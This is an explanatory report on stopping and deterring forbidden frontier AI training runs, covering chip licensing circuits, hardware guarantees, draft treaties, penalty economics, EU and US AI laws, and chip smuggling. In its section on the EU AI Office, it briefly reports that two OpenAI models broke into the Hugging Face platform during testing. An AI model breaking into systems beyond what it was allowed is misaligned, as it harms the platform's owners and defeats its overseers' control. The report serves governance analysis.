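| Limits on links between chips | A list of chips that may exchange data at full speed | Fast groups of chips with slow links between them | The chipmaker and the government that sets the limit | Speculative inside chips, near-term for a data centre's other equipment |
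| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantee | A job and a set of rules | A job that stays within the rules, with a signed record | Whoever can change the rules | Needs research and development |

The simplest method of prevention is to require approval before a run. The developer submits its plan to an authority and may start training only once the authority agrees. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, four of which include this approval step.

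Approval binds only developers who apply, and developers may avoid applying by staying below the threshold. Ansari lists four ways to do this that Pistillo and Villalobos identified. A developer can fine-tune an existing model with less compute than the threshold, transfer abilities from a larger model to a smaller one, enlarge a model after training it below the threshold, or shift compute from training the model to running it. An authority could close some of these gaps by counting the compute that went into earlier models, but a rule on training can't cover the compute that a finished model uses.

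Chip licences also affect developers who never apply for approval. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes thousands of small security circuits spread across each chip. Each one controls something the chip can't do without, such as addition or the routing of data, and works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the circuit has an allowance of zero.
2. The circuit generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to the authority that issues licences.
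3. If the authority agrees, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so the owner can't use the same licence twice.
4. The circuit checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the circuit blocks its part of the chip.

The chip stops unless it keeps receiving permission, because a switch-off signal would be less reliable: an owner could block it by shielding the chip and disconnecting it from the internet. To use a chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of its licensing circuits without damaging the parts they control. Petrie estimates that 10,000 of these circuits would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100. The design is mainly meant to stop a secret private project with around $1 billion to spend. Petrie treats a state that openly tries to unlock its chips as a harder case.

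A licence limits how much a chip computes without revealing what the computation is, so the authority still needs a reason to refuse renewal. A refusal also takes effect only once the chips have used up their current allowance. If the authority stops renewing licences on day 15 of the forbidden run, just after the chips have received a week's allowance, they can perform another 2.3 × 10^25 operations, and the run stops at about 73 per cent of the limit. With a month's allowance, the run would finish. Shorter licences stop a run sooner, but they would also cut off lawful users sooner if the network failed. Petrie suggests licences that last several days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup.

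The signing key is an obvious target for attackers, who could steal it to issue unlimited licences or destroy every copy to permanently disable the chips. Petrie recommends keeping backups in different places and using separate keys for different batches of chips. A government with sole control of the key could also abuse it, for example by cutting off another country's data centres during a trade dispute. Ansari considers the political objection to this power more serious than the technical obstacles.

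Dividing control among several governments reduces this danger. A licence, or the permission for one large run, would then need signatures from all or most of them, much as two people must act together to launch a nuclear weapon. Nobody has built a prototype, and it is unclear what should happen when a government doesn't answer. Suppose five governments renew licences every week, and each answers on time in 99 per cent of cases:

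chance that all five answer on time: 0.99^5 ≈ 95%

If all five governments must sign each renewal, renewals fail two or three times a year and lawful work stops. Requiring only three signatures almost eliminates these failures, but it allows three governments to switch off the chips of the other two.

### Limits built into the hardware

Limits on the links between chips work without anyone having to make decisions about individual runs. The manufacturer defines a group of chips that can exchange data at full speed and slows every connection to chips outside the group. One proposal that Ansari describes would keep those outside connections below 1 gigabyte per second, about a hundredth of the speed at which servers exchange data today.

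Slow links between chips delay every update during training. For a model with 405 billion parameters, like Meta's Llama 3.1, one update is about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending it over a single link takes 13.5 minutes at 1 gigabyte a second, compared with about eight seconds at 100 gigabytes a second. Over 10,000 updates, the total transfer time grows from less than a day to 94 days. Answering users' questions requires far less communication, so the same chips could still run finished models.

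Developers can get around the limit by exchanging results less often. If the groups combine their work only once every hundred updates, the waiting time falls below a day again, though the model may learn less from each update. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Ansari found no analysis of which limit would prevent frontier training without also harming scientific computing.

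A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee could enforce more specific rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design that seals an AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the chip pass through this processor, which can check them against a set of rules. It could, for example, count the operations in a training run and stop the chip at the limit. Breaking into the enclosure would erase the secret keys inside or permanently disable the chip. The rules are software, so governments could change them without replacing the hardware, but they would have to agree on who may approve a new version.

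*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers versions built into new chips, versions added to existing chips, and versions that change only the firmware. Ansari reports that the designers are confident some version is feasible but expect early ones to be less secure. Good physical protection could take several years, and nobody has published an estimate of how much the second processor would slow the chip down. The enclosure also creates a single point of failure, which Petrie's thousands of separate circuits avoid.

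### Interrupting a run in progress

If a forbidden run has already started on rented chips, the cloud provider can suspend the customer's account. Ansari rates this as ready for use, since providers already do it routinely. The customer may move to a provider in a less strict country, but it first has to find thousands of available chips and transfer the partly trained model. Freezing the customer's stored files as well would make moving much harder, unless the customer has copies elsewhere. Suspending an account doesn't stop companies that train on their own chips.

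Inspectors can stop a forbidden training run by cutting the power. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an operator can do this for a whole facility from a single point, and Barnett suggests that inspectors from rival states could then confirm that the hardware stays off. But in the worked example, cutting the power would stop the 61,400 chips doing legitimate work along with the 38,600 in the forbidden run. Any users the site serves would also lose service.

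Disabling individual chips remotely would do less damage, but shutting a chip down completely still stops any other work on it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) suggests slowing chips down instead. The proposed circuits restrict a chip's access to its fast internal memory, for example by reducing the amount it can use or delaying each request. In simulations of an Nvidia A100 running language models, cutting one of these memory resources to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80 per cent. The simulated chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, well under a thousandth of a second.

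Slowing a run gives the verifier more time to prove its case. If training also slowed by 80 per cent, the 15 days of work left after discovery on day 15 would take 75 days. An innocent developer would lose time but could keep working while the verifier investigated. However, Ma and Forzani simulated running a model, not training one. Delaying memory requests slowed the generation of text but barely affected the processing of the user's prompt, while reducing the available memory mainly slowed prompt processing. Developers of a throttle for training would have to find out which restrictions slow training.

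### A draft agreement that switches unverified chips off

Most of these hardware features will not be available soon. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by another four years before enough chips have the features. If work began at the end of 2026, enough chips would have them in mid-2032 at the earliest. Firmware changes could reach some existing chips faster, but an owner whose chips are in an unknown location can refuse to install them.

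The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI, has drafted an agreement that could start without new chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Further training of existing models would be limited to 10^23 FLOP.

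A verifier can't expect to interrupt a run in time at these thresholds, because the 38,600 chips in the worked example would reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. The draft therefore relies on controlling the chips before training begins. Within 120 days, each country would have to place every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared, monitored facility. Large data centres could stay where they are and in private hands, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s outside the system would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, even with efficient 8-bit arithmetic.

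Before a run that needs approval, the developer would submit its code, data and compute estimate. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. They would also check that the code used only methods from an approved list. Scher and colleagues compare this continuous oversight to that of American meat plants, which can't slaughter animals unless government inspectors are present. The coalition's technical body could later order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

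If the technical body can't establish what a group of chips is doing, the owner has to switch them off, and inspectors or other approved methods confirm that they stay off. Doubt is then enough to stop the work, so the verifier doesn't have to prove a violation before the deadline. This greatly improves the chances of prevention, but honest owners lose the use of their chips whenever the verification technology is inadequate. Scher and colleagues also allow for remote deactivation and limits on links, and hope that better technology will let more chips run with fewer inspectors.

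The draft's voting rules make it easier to prevent a training run than to stop one that has started. Inspectors from both the United States and China must approve a run, so neither country can lawfully start one over the other's objection. But each member of the governing council, initially only these two countries, can veto the technical body's decisions, so the draft seems to let a country block an order to pause its own run. Barring members from vetoing such orders would close this gap but might make the agreement less acceptable to them.

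A country could also break the agreement openly by expelling the inspectors and turning the power back on. Scher and colleagues accept this risk because destroying the chips would also prevent their use for permitted work. They estimate that if the world dismantled both its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. With the chips still in place, other states would have to respond quickly with sanctions or, in the extreme case, by disrupting the project directly. Scher and colleagues concede that governments currently lack the political will for such an agreement.

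### What a stopped run leaves behind

Switching off the chips doesn't erase the partly trained model. Developers save checkpoints so that they can resume training after a hardware failure, and a violator can use its own checkpoints to resume after a halt, on other chips if necessary. The partly trained model may also already be useful.

The earlier the verifier stops a run, the more work remains. If the run in the worked example is stopped on day 27, only 10^25 operations remain. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s, too small for satellites to find reliably, could finish them in 116 days. If the run is stopped on day 15, the same site would need about 19 months. Better algorithms could shorten these times. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

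If a developer resumes a halted run, the rule should therefore count the compute used before the halt towards the limit. The Institute's draft requires approval before a halted run can continue, but a developer training at a secret site won't ask for it.

To keep the checkpoints from reaching such a site, the verifier needs controls in place before training starts. One option, described by Harack and colleagues, is to use two keys, one held by the prover and one by the verifier, to encrypt everything that leaves a data centre. The prover could then copy the files but not read them elsewhere without the verifier's help. This works only if the equipment is secure and no data leaves by another route. If a readable checkpoint has already left the data centre, the verifier can only search for the chips that might finish the training, while governments use whatever legal powers they have to restrict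 the model.

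## Penalties and what they can deter

A penalty comes after the violation, so it can prevent a prohibited training run only by influencing the developer's decision to start. A developer that expects to lose more than it gains from the run will use its chips for permitted work instead. Economists have a simple model of this decision, which helps in judging whether the fines in today's AI laws are large enough to deter violations.

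### When the expected penalty exceeds the gain

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) treats law-breaking as an ordinary economic choice. People commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from the best lawful use of their time and money. Becker meant this account to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as robbery. The assumption probably fits companies better than burglars, since companies routinely compare costs and returns.

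In Becker's model, the offender's expected benefit is:

expected utility = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment expressed in money, p is the chance of conviction, and U describes how much the offender values each amount of money. Becker's p covers the whole path from offence to conviction. For compute rules it helps to split it in two, because inspectors determine whether anyone notices the run, while a board or a court determines whether anything follows. For a developer that cares only about the average result, the penalty deters the run when:

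G < d × c × P

- G is the gain from the forbidden run, compared with lawful use of the same chips.
- d is the chance that someone detects the run.
- c is the chance that detection leads to a penalty.
- P is the penalty.

Suppose the forbidden model would earn its developer an extra $1 billion, and both chances are one half:

P > $1 billion / (0.5 × 0.5) = $4 billion

Because three out of four violators escape punishment, the penalty has to be four times the gain to deter them. If better inspections raise the chance of detection to 90 per cent, the level used in the chip-sampling example, the necessary penalty falls to $2.2 billion. But if political allies then block penalties for all but one in twenty findings, it rises to $22 billion.

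In this formula, a small, likely penalty deters as well as a large, unlikely one. A government could therefore save money by employing fewer inspectors and raising fines. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the economics of enforcement, credit Becker with the conclusion that the best fine is the highest possible one. With training runs, the saving soon reaches a limit because few developers could pay the fines required. In the example, if violators had only a 1 per cent chance of being fined, the fine would have to exceed $100 billion. Becker also mentions that people with judicial experience commonly believe the chance of punishment matters more than its severity.

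If every breach carried the heaviest penalty, a developer that had passed the limit by a tenth would face no greater penalty for training to ten times the limit. Penalties that rise with the harm give even a violator a reason to stop, which Polinsky and Shavell call marginal deterrence. A compute rule could do this by tying the fine to the amount of compute above the limit.

The $4 billion in the example is based on the developer's gain. Polinsky and Shavell's basic formula instead sets the fine at the harm divided by the chance of detection. A company facing that fine goes ahead only if it gains more than others lose, which is sensible for pollution. But a ban should stop the training run however much the developer hopes to earn. Nobody can reliably estimate the harm from a model that doesn't exist yet, so the gain is also the more practical starting point.

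### Delay and mistaken findings

A developer will worry less about a fine that it may pay in several years than about one due next month. If r is the yearly rate at which it discounts future losses and t is the delay in years, the condition becomes:

P > G × (1 + r)^t / (d × c)

At an annual discount rate of 10 per cent, a three-year delay raises the necessary penalty from $4 billion to $5.3 billion, and a ten-year delay raises it to $10.4 billion. Developers in a close race may discount the future much more steeply, because they expect to benefit immediately from finishing first and may not exist when the fine arrives. At 30 per cent, a three-year delay raises the necessary penalty to $8.8 billion.

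Mistakes weaken deterrence too. Clearing a guilty developer obviously lowers the expected fine. Punishing an innocent one has a less obvious effect: it makes obeying the rule less valuable, because obedience no longer protects against the fine. In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, the two errors count equally:

G < (1 − a − b) × d × P

Here *a* is the chance that the authority wrongly clears a guilty developer under investigation, and *b* is the chance that it wrongly punishes an innocent one. In the example, *a* is one half. If *b* is one tenth, the necessary penalty rises from $4 billion to $5 billion. A higher standard of proof lowers *b* but raises *a*, so only better evidence reduces both.

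### Acting before the harm or after it

A government can also choose when to act. *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) classifies enforcement methods partly by when the authorities step in. They can prevent an act, punish it whether or not it does harm, or wait for the harm and make the responsible party pay. For a training run, these options correspond to refusing a chip licence, fining the developer for passing the threshold, and suing it after its model has hurt someone.

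In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) lists four factors that determine whether regulation in advance or liability afterwards is preferable: who knows more about the risk, whether the violator could pay for the harm, whether the violator might escape a lawsuit, and what each method costs to run.

**Ability to pay.** *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) gives the example of an act that brings a person a benefit of 50 and has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm of 1,000. If the law punishes only when harm occurs, it deters only people with assets of at least 500, because a 10 per cent chance of losing 500 is an expected loss of 50. If the law reliably punishes the act itself, it can deter people with assets of only 50.

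The difference is much larger for rare disasters. Suppose a forbidden run brings the developer $1 billion and has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, ten times the gain. A developer would need assets of at least $100 billion for the threat of damages to outweigh its gain. A fine for the run itself would deter a developer with assets of $1 billion if detection and punishment were certain, or $4 billion at the earlier odds.

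Even $4 billion is more than some violators would own. The forbidden run in the worked example uses 38,600 chips for 30 days, or about 28 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $56 million. A start-up that raised $100 million could pay for the run and have $44 million left. The state couldn't collect more than that, so a larger fine would deter the start-up no further. This favours prevention.

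Penalties deter less when offenders are likely to escape them. Someone harmed by a falling crane knows whom to sue. Shavell contrasts such cases with a leak from a nuclear plant, where victims may be unable to show that the leak caused their cancers. Harm from an AI model could be just as hard to trace, especially if someone stole the weights or ran a copy anonymously. The amount of compute used in a training run is easier to establish than the cause of an attack years later, at least on chips that inspectors can check. If the run used hidden chips, penalties based on compute and penalties based on harm may both fail.

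Irreversible harm falls under the ability to pay on Shavell's list of conditions, because no company owns enough to compensate for mass deaths. Irreversibility also changes how many violations a government can accept. Polinsky and Shavell find that the best enforcement leaves some violators undeterred, because deterring the last few costs more than the harm it would prevent. That is reasonable for speeding, where the harms are small and numerous, but a single training run could do harm that no later penalty repairs.

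The less the state knows about an act compared with the person committing it, the stronger the case for waiting to intervene. A developer usually knows its data, methods and test results better than any regulator, and a ban on all training runs above a threshold would stop harmless ones too. But before training, the developer doesn't know precisely what the model will be able to do either, which weakens this argument.

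Shavell observes that safety regulators handle their ignorance by regulating what they can easily judge and check. They require a hotel to install sprinklers but don't dictate how much wood it keeps in the basement. Like the sprinkler rule, a compute threshold is easy to state and measure, but it is a weaker indicator of danger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* therefore recommends treating a threshold as a trigger for closer scrutiny. Erben and colleagues similarly want the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

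**Administrative cost.** Penalising harm after it happens is usually cheaper than checking risky acts beforehand, because most risky acts do no harm and need no investigation. Putting a police officer in every car would prevent bad driving but cost far too much. Shavell (2012) adds that a court can examine behaviour in more detail when it looks only at cases that ended in harm. The cost advantage shrinks when there are few acts to check. A regulator with 20 models to supervise is closer to Shavell's example of a reservoir, where a fence costs less than guards who try to catch polluters.

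The largest training runs are good candidates for rules that apply before harm occurs, because there are few of them, any harm is hard to trace, and developers may be unable to pay for it. But regulators' limited information restricts what those rules can sensibly require. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell concludes that it is generally best to use both regulation and liability. Regulators can require the precautions they are able to check, and the threat of damages gives developers a reason to be careful about the rest.

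### Fines, prison, deletion and the loss of chips

Fines are the cheapest penalty to impose because they transfer money without destroying anything. Polinsky and Shavell recommend fining violators up to their full wealth before resorting to prison. But a fined developer keeps the model, and if the model earns more than the fine, the developer can treat the fine as a cost of doing business.

A fine on a company may also fail to punish the people who made the decision. Shareholders pay it, while the executive who approved the run may already have collected a bonus or left. Personal liability gives executives their own reason to refuse, and criminal liability works even on people with little money. A secret run would also be harder to staff if engineers risked prosecution for taking part. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that the first years in prison may weigh most heavily on offenders, so a short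 sentence that offenders are likely to receive may deter better than a long one they will probably avoid. American courts already impose prison terms for chip smuggling. For a training run, prosecutors would have to prove who knew that it broke the rule, which is hard when hundreds of people each do a small part of the work.

Fines and prison only punish, while withdrawing or deleting the model also removes some of the gain from breaking the rules. In 2021, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo app company Everalbum to delete models and algorithms it had developed with its users' photos. Withdrawal is weaker than deletion, since a developer that stops selling a model can still use it internally to write code or train a successor. Deletion is hard to confirm, though, and the engineers keep what they learned.

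Removing the gain lowers the fine that deterrence requires, but by less than one might expect. If the authority takes away a share s of the gain whenever it punishes a violator, the condition becomes:

P > G × (1 / (d × c) − s)

If the chances of detection and punishment are both one half, taking away the whole $1 billion gain lowers the necessary fine from $4 billion to $3 billion. The effect is small because three violators in four still keep everything. If the combined chance were 90 per cent, the necessary fine would fall from $1.1 billion to about $110 million. Deletion can therefore replace most of a fine only when violators are almost sure to lose the model.

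It also has to come quickly. Developers often replace their leading models within a year, so a withdrawal order issued after three years may remove a product that nobody uses any more. By then the developer will have earned most of the $1 billion, and s will be close to zero.

Confiscating chips makes another forbidden run harder, but it doesn't remove the model. The chips in the worked example are worth about $1.16 billion. With a one-in-four chance of losing them, the expected loss is only $290 million, so confiscation alone would not deter a developer who stood to gain $1 billion. If the developer rented its chips, confiscating them would punish the cloud provider, which may have known nothing about the run. Barring the developer from cloud services would be better in that case, though it works only if other providers also refuse to serve the developer.

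### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act and the AI laws in California and New York use compute thresholds to determine which developers must report, test and manage risks, and the fines are for failing to do so. None of the three laws bans training above a threshold, so a developer can train a model with 10^27 FLOP without breaking them if it carries out all its duties.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
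|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties since August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Threshold | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers above $500 million in annual revenue | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duties | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the model against theft | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish reports on new models, report incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents |
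| Who might notice a breach | The AI Office, business customers, whistleblowers | Staff, readers of the published documents, state officials | A new state office, staff, readers of the published documents |
| Power to stop or withdraw | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model, but no express power to halt training | No licensing or recall power | No licensing or recall power |
| Highest fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

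The duties in the table apply to providers of models above the Act's threshold. The Act presumes that these models pose a systemic risk, meaning one serious enough to affect the EU as a whole.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these providers. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can investigate and fine them from 2 August 2026. It can also ask for corrective measures, which the European Commission's *Article 93* page says include restricting a model's availability, withdrawing it and recalling it. These measures all concern models on the market, so the Act is poorly suited to stopping a training run in progress.

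According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the same maximum fine applies to breaking the Act's rules, withholding or falsifying information, ignoring a requested measure and refusing access for an evaluation. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, share its preliminary findings and hear the provider's side. On appeal, the Court of Justice can increase the fine as well as reduce it.

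The shared maximum gives a provider a reason to refuse an evaluation that would expose a serious breach. Refusing access risks no higher a fine than the breach itself and may keep the evidence hidden. The Commission could fine the provider for the refusal and later for the breach, but it would still have to prove the breach.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems but left the August date for general-purpose models in place. It also added *Article 75c*, which lets the AI Office impose daily payments, capped at 5 per cent of income or turnover, until a company complies. These payments apply to certain AI systems, such as a chatbot whose maker also developed the underlying model, and to AI built into very large online platforms. They don't apply to general-purpose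 models as such, so the office can't impose them on a developer just for failing to report its training compute.

Under the European rules for those systems, the office has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock on Google*, describes a draft regulation of October 2026 under which any of six investigative steps would restart that period, to a maximum of ten years. This would make it harder for a company to escape a fine by dragging out the case, but it would also allow the long delays that weaken deterrence.

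The EU's experience with online platforms suggests that delays of a few years are likely. The Commission opened several cases under the Digital Services Act soon after its rules began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that none led to a fine in the first year. The Commission imposed the first fine, €120 million on the social network X, in December 2025, about two years after opening that case.

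Enforcement against AI developers has begun with formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent the first of these on 24 August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their safety duties. Developers can be fined for a false answer, so the requests create a legal risk for them even before the office finds any other breach.

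It is less clear who would notice a false answer. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff. Christoph cites a recommendation to have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office can compare a developer's own compute figures with each other, as Erben and colleagues propose, but this would not detect false figures that are consistent with each other.

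The office has therefore opened channels for others to report problems. Anyone can file a complaint, companies that build on a model can report its provider, and people who work with a provider can report it confidentially. Without these channels, the EU may learn of a problem only when the developer announces it. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

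### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The two American state laws use a higher threshold and much lower fines. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill with a compute threshold, SB 1047, but signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks.

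Developers of covered models must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. Outsiders can compare a developer's published framework with its behaviour, but they couldn't tell from public information if it had secretly skipped a test. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the fine, which is at most $1 million per violation.

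New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed amendments with the legislature that brought it close to SB 53 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and the attorney general can sue those that fail to report or make false statements. Developers' duties under the act begin on 1 January 2027.

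A threshold of 10^26 FLOP of training compute leaves out many current models, including most of Anthropic's 2026 releases. Anthropic still has company-wide duties if any of its models exceeds the threshold, but the duties for each new model would not apply to those below it. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP should cover more of them.

Both state laws also face opposition from the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and called for federal legislation to override many of them. Overriding a state law takes an act of Congress or a court ruling that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, so an executive order can't do it alone. But even an unsuccessful challenge may weaken deterrence, because a developer that expects a court to strike down the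 law will see less chance of paying a fine.

### What the maximum fines can deter

The deterrence formula shows how large a gain each of these fines can outweigh. The table keeps both chances at one half and discounts the delay at 10 per cent. The European figures include fines for a hypothetical company with a turnover of €20 billion and for one the size of Alphabet, for which Christoph puts the maximum fine at more than €9 billion.

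| Fine | Maximum | Largest gain it outweighs | If payment comes three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $250,000 | $188,000 |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | $750,000 | $563,000 |
| EU AI Act, small developer | €15 million | €3.75 million | €2.8 million |
| EU AI Act, turnover of €20 billion | €600 million | €150 million | €113 million |
| EU AI Act, company of Alphabet's size | €9 billion | €2.25 billion | €1.7 billion |

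The state fines are far too small to deter a violation worth $1 billion. Even if detection and punishment were certain and immediate, California would have to prove more than a thousand separate violations for its fines to exceed that gain. The European fine could deter such a violation, but at these odds only for a company with a turnover above €133 billion. That threshold assumes a gain of €1 billion rather than $1 billion.

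This comparison somewhat understates the laws' deterrent effect, because none of them forbids the run that earns the $1 billion. Deterrence depends on how much a developer gains by neglecting a duty. If skipping a report saves $200,000 in staff time, a $1 million fine outweighs the saving even when three in four violators escape. If an honest report would delay a profitable release by a month, the gain from avoiding it could be hundreds of times larger, and the fine would do little to deter the developer. The state laws can therefore make routine disclosure worthwhile, but they are weakest when the information would damage the developer most.

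The European fine has a similar weakness for most companies. Three per cent of annual turnover is about 11 days of sales, so a one-in-four chance of paying it has an expected cost of less than three days of sales. A company could reasonably accept that risk to release an important model several weeks before its rivals.

Violators can face consequences beyond formal penalties. Becker's model allows for other influences on offending, including a person's willingness to break the law and the nuisance of arrests that don't result in conviction. Christoph reports that online platforms took the Digital Services Act more seriously once the Commission began asking questions and publishing preliminary findings, long before it fined anyone. An AI developer might likewise fear losing customers, staff or government contracts. These losses could be many times larger than a $1 million fine, but they depend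 on how others react, and a developer with the best model may keep its customers anyway.

For a large developer, the EU's power to withdraw a model may be a stronger threat than the fine. If a company earned a fifth of its total turnover from selling one model in the EU, keeping that model off the market for a year would cost it 20 per cent of its turnover, almost seven times the maximum fine of 3 per cent. But the Commission has to request the withdrawal, and the penalty in Article 101 for ignoring the request is another fine with the same limit. A developer willing to pay that fine could keep selling the model while it fought the decision in court.

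## Export controls on AI chips as a working test

The AI laws of the EU, California and New York are too new to show how often violators are penalized. American export controls on AI chips have a longer record. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China and several other countries since 2022, and smugglers have broken the rule often enough that investigators, prosecutors and judges have had real cases to handle.

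Export controls govern who holds chips, not what anyone trains on them. A company may train a model of any size on chips it lawfully owns, while smuggling a chip is a crime even if the buyer only uses it to run a model that answers customers' questions. Most defendants in smuggling cases are traders who earn money on each shipment, not developers who want a model. The enforcement record can therefore show how well a government finds hidden chips and how quickly it punishes those responsible, but not whether inspectors could prove that a forbidden training run took place.

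### Export licences and resale

Prevention starts with the export licence. A company must get one from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, before it ships a controlled chip to a restricted destination.

Licensing works best on the first sale, because only a few companies design the chips and they have large lawful businesses to lose. Later sales are harder to control, as researcher Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explained in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026). A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each transaction is an opportunity to divert it. Most of the chips are also made outside the United States, where American police can do less to intercept them.

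*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China Through Shell Firms* (Faisal, 2026) describes a fairly standard way that smugglers exploit this chain. A front company buys the hardware legally from an American supplier, the paperwork names a buyer who never takes delivery, and a broker in Southeast Asia sends the shipment on to China. The government's natural response is to require licences for exports to the transit countries too. The Commerce Department has said it will do this for advanced chips going to five countries, with an exception for US-based businesses, according to *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026).

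A government can also loosen its own rule, so licensing prevents sales only as long as the government wants it to. The United States has decided to allow sales to China of the H200, a more capable successor to the H100. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) concludes that this helps Chinese firms make up for their shortage of computing power in the short term, without slowing China's effort to replace American chips with its own. CyberScoop reported that prosecutors nevertheless kept bringing cases over unlicensed sales of the same technology.

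### How many chips smugglers have moved

Tavenner cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. That is as much computing power as one or two of the largest AI supercomputers had in early 2026. If each chip were as fast as an H100 and one owner held them all, they could perform 10^26 operations in less than three days at full use. The chips probably belong to many owners, but the worked example needs only 38,600 of them.

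Nobody has counted these chips. Court cases and journalists have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, and adding those up gives a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, have built statistical models on top of such reports to estimate the rest. The result depends heavily on how much smuggling remains undiscovered:

total smuggled = chips in known schemes / (1 − share that remains hidden)

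Suppose, for illustration, that the known schemes moved 45,000 chips. The total would be 90,000 if half of all smuggling is hidden, and 450,000 if 90 per cent is. Feldgoise gives 50 and 90 per cent as examples of how far the hidden share might vary, and that difference alone changes the total fivefold.

AI chips have reached Russia as well as China. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months.

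### How investigators find them

BIS looks for signs of chip diversion in trade and licensing data, intelligence reports, tips from industry and companies' reports of their own mistakes. It also sends officials abroad to check whether buyers have the goods they ordered. American authorities have hidden tracking devices in shipments they considered risky, according to a Reuters investigation quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Officials can use a tracker to follow a crate to a warehouse, but it is of little use once someone unpacks the servers.

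These methods require staff, and BIS has few available. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as "extremely constrained" and suppressing smuggling with them as almost impossible. Feldgoise says that no enforcement could stop all smuggling, but that finding and breaking up the large rings reduces how many chips they can divert later.

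### Locating a chip by timing its reply

A chip could also help to report its own location. In ping-based location verification, a trusted server at a known place measures how long the chip takes to answer:

1. The server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and records the time for the round trip.

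The signature identifies the chip, and the fresh random number prevents the owner from replaying an old answer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second, and the signal has to go both ways. A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore limits the distance:

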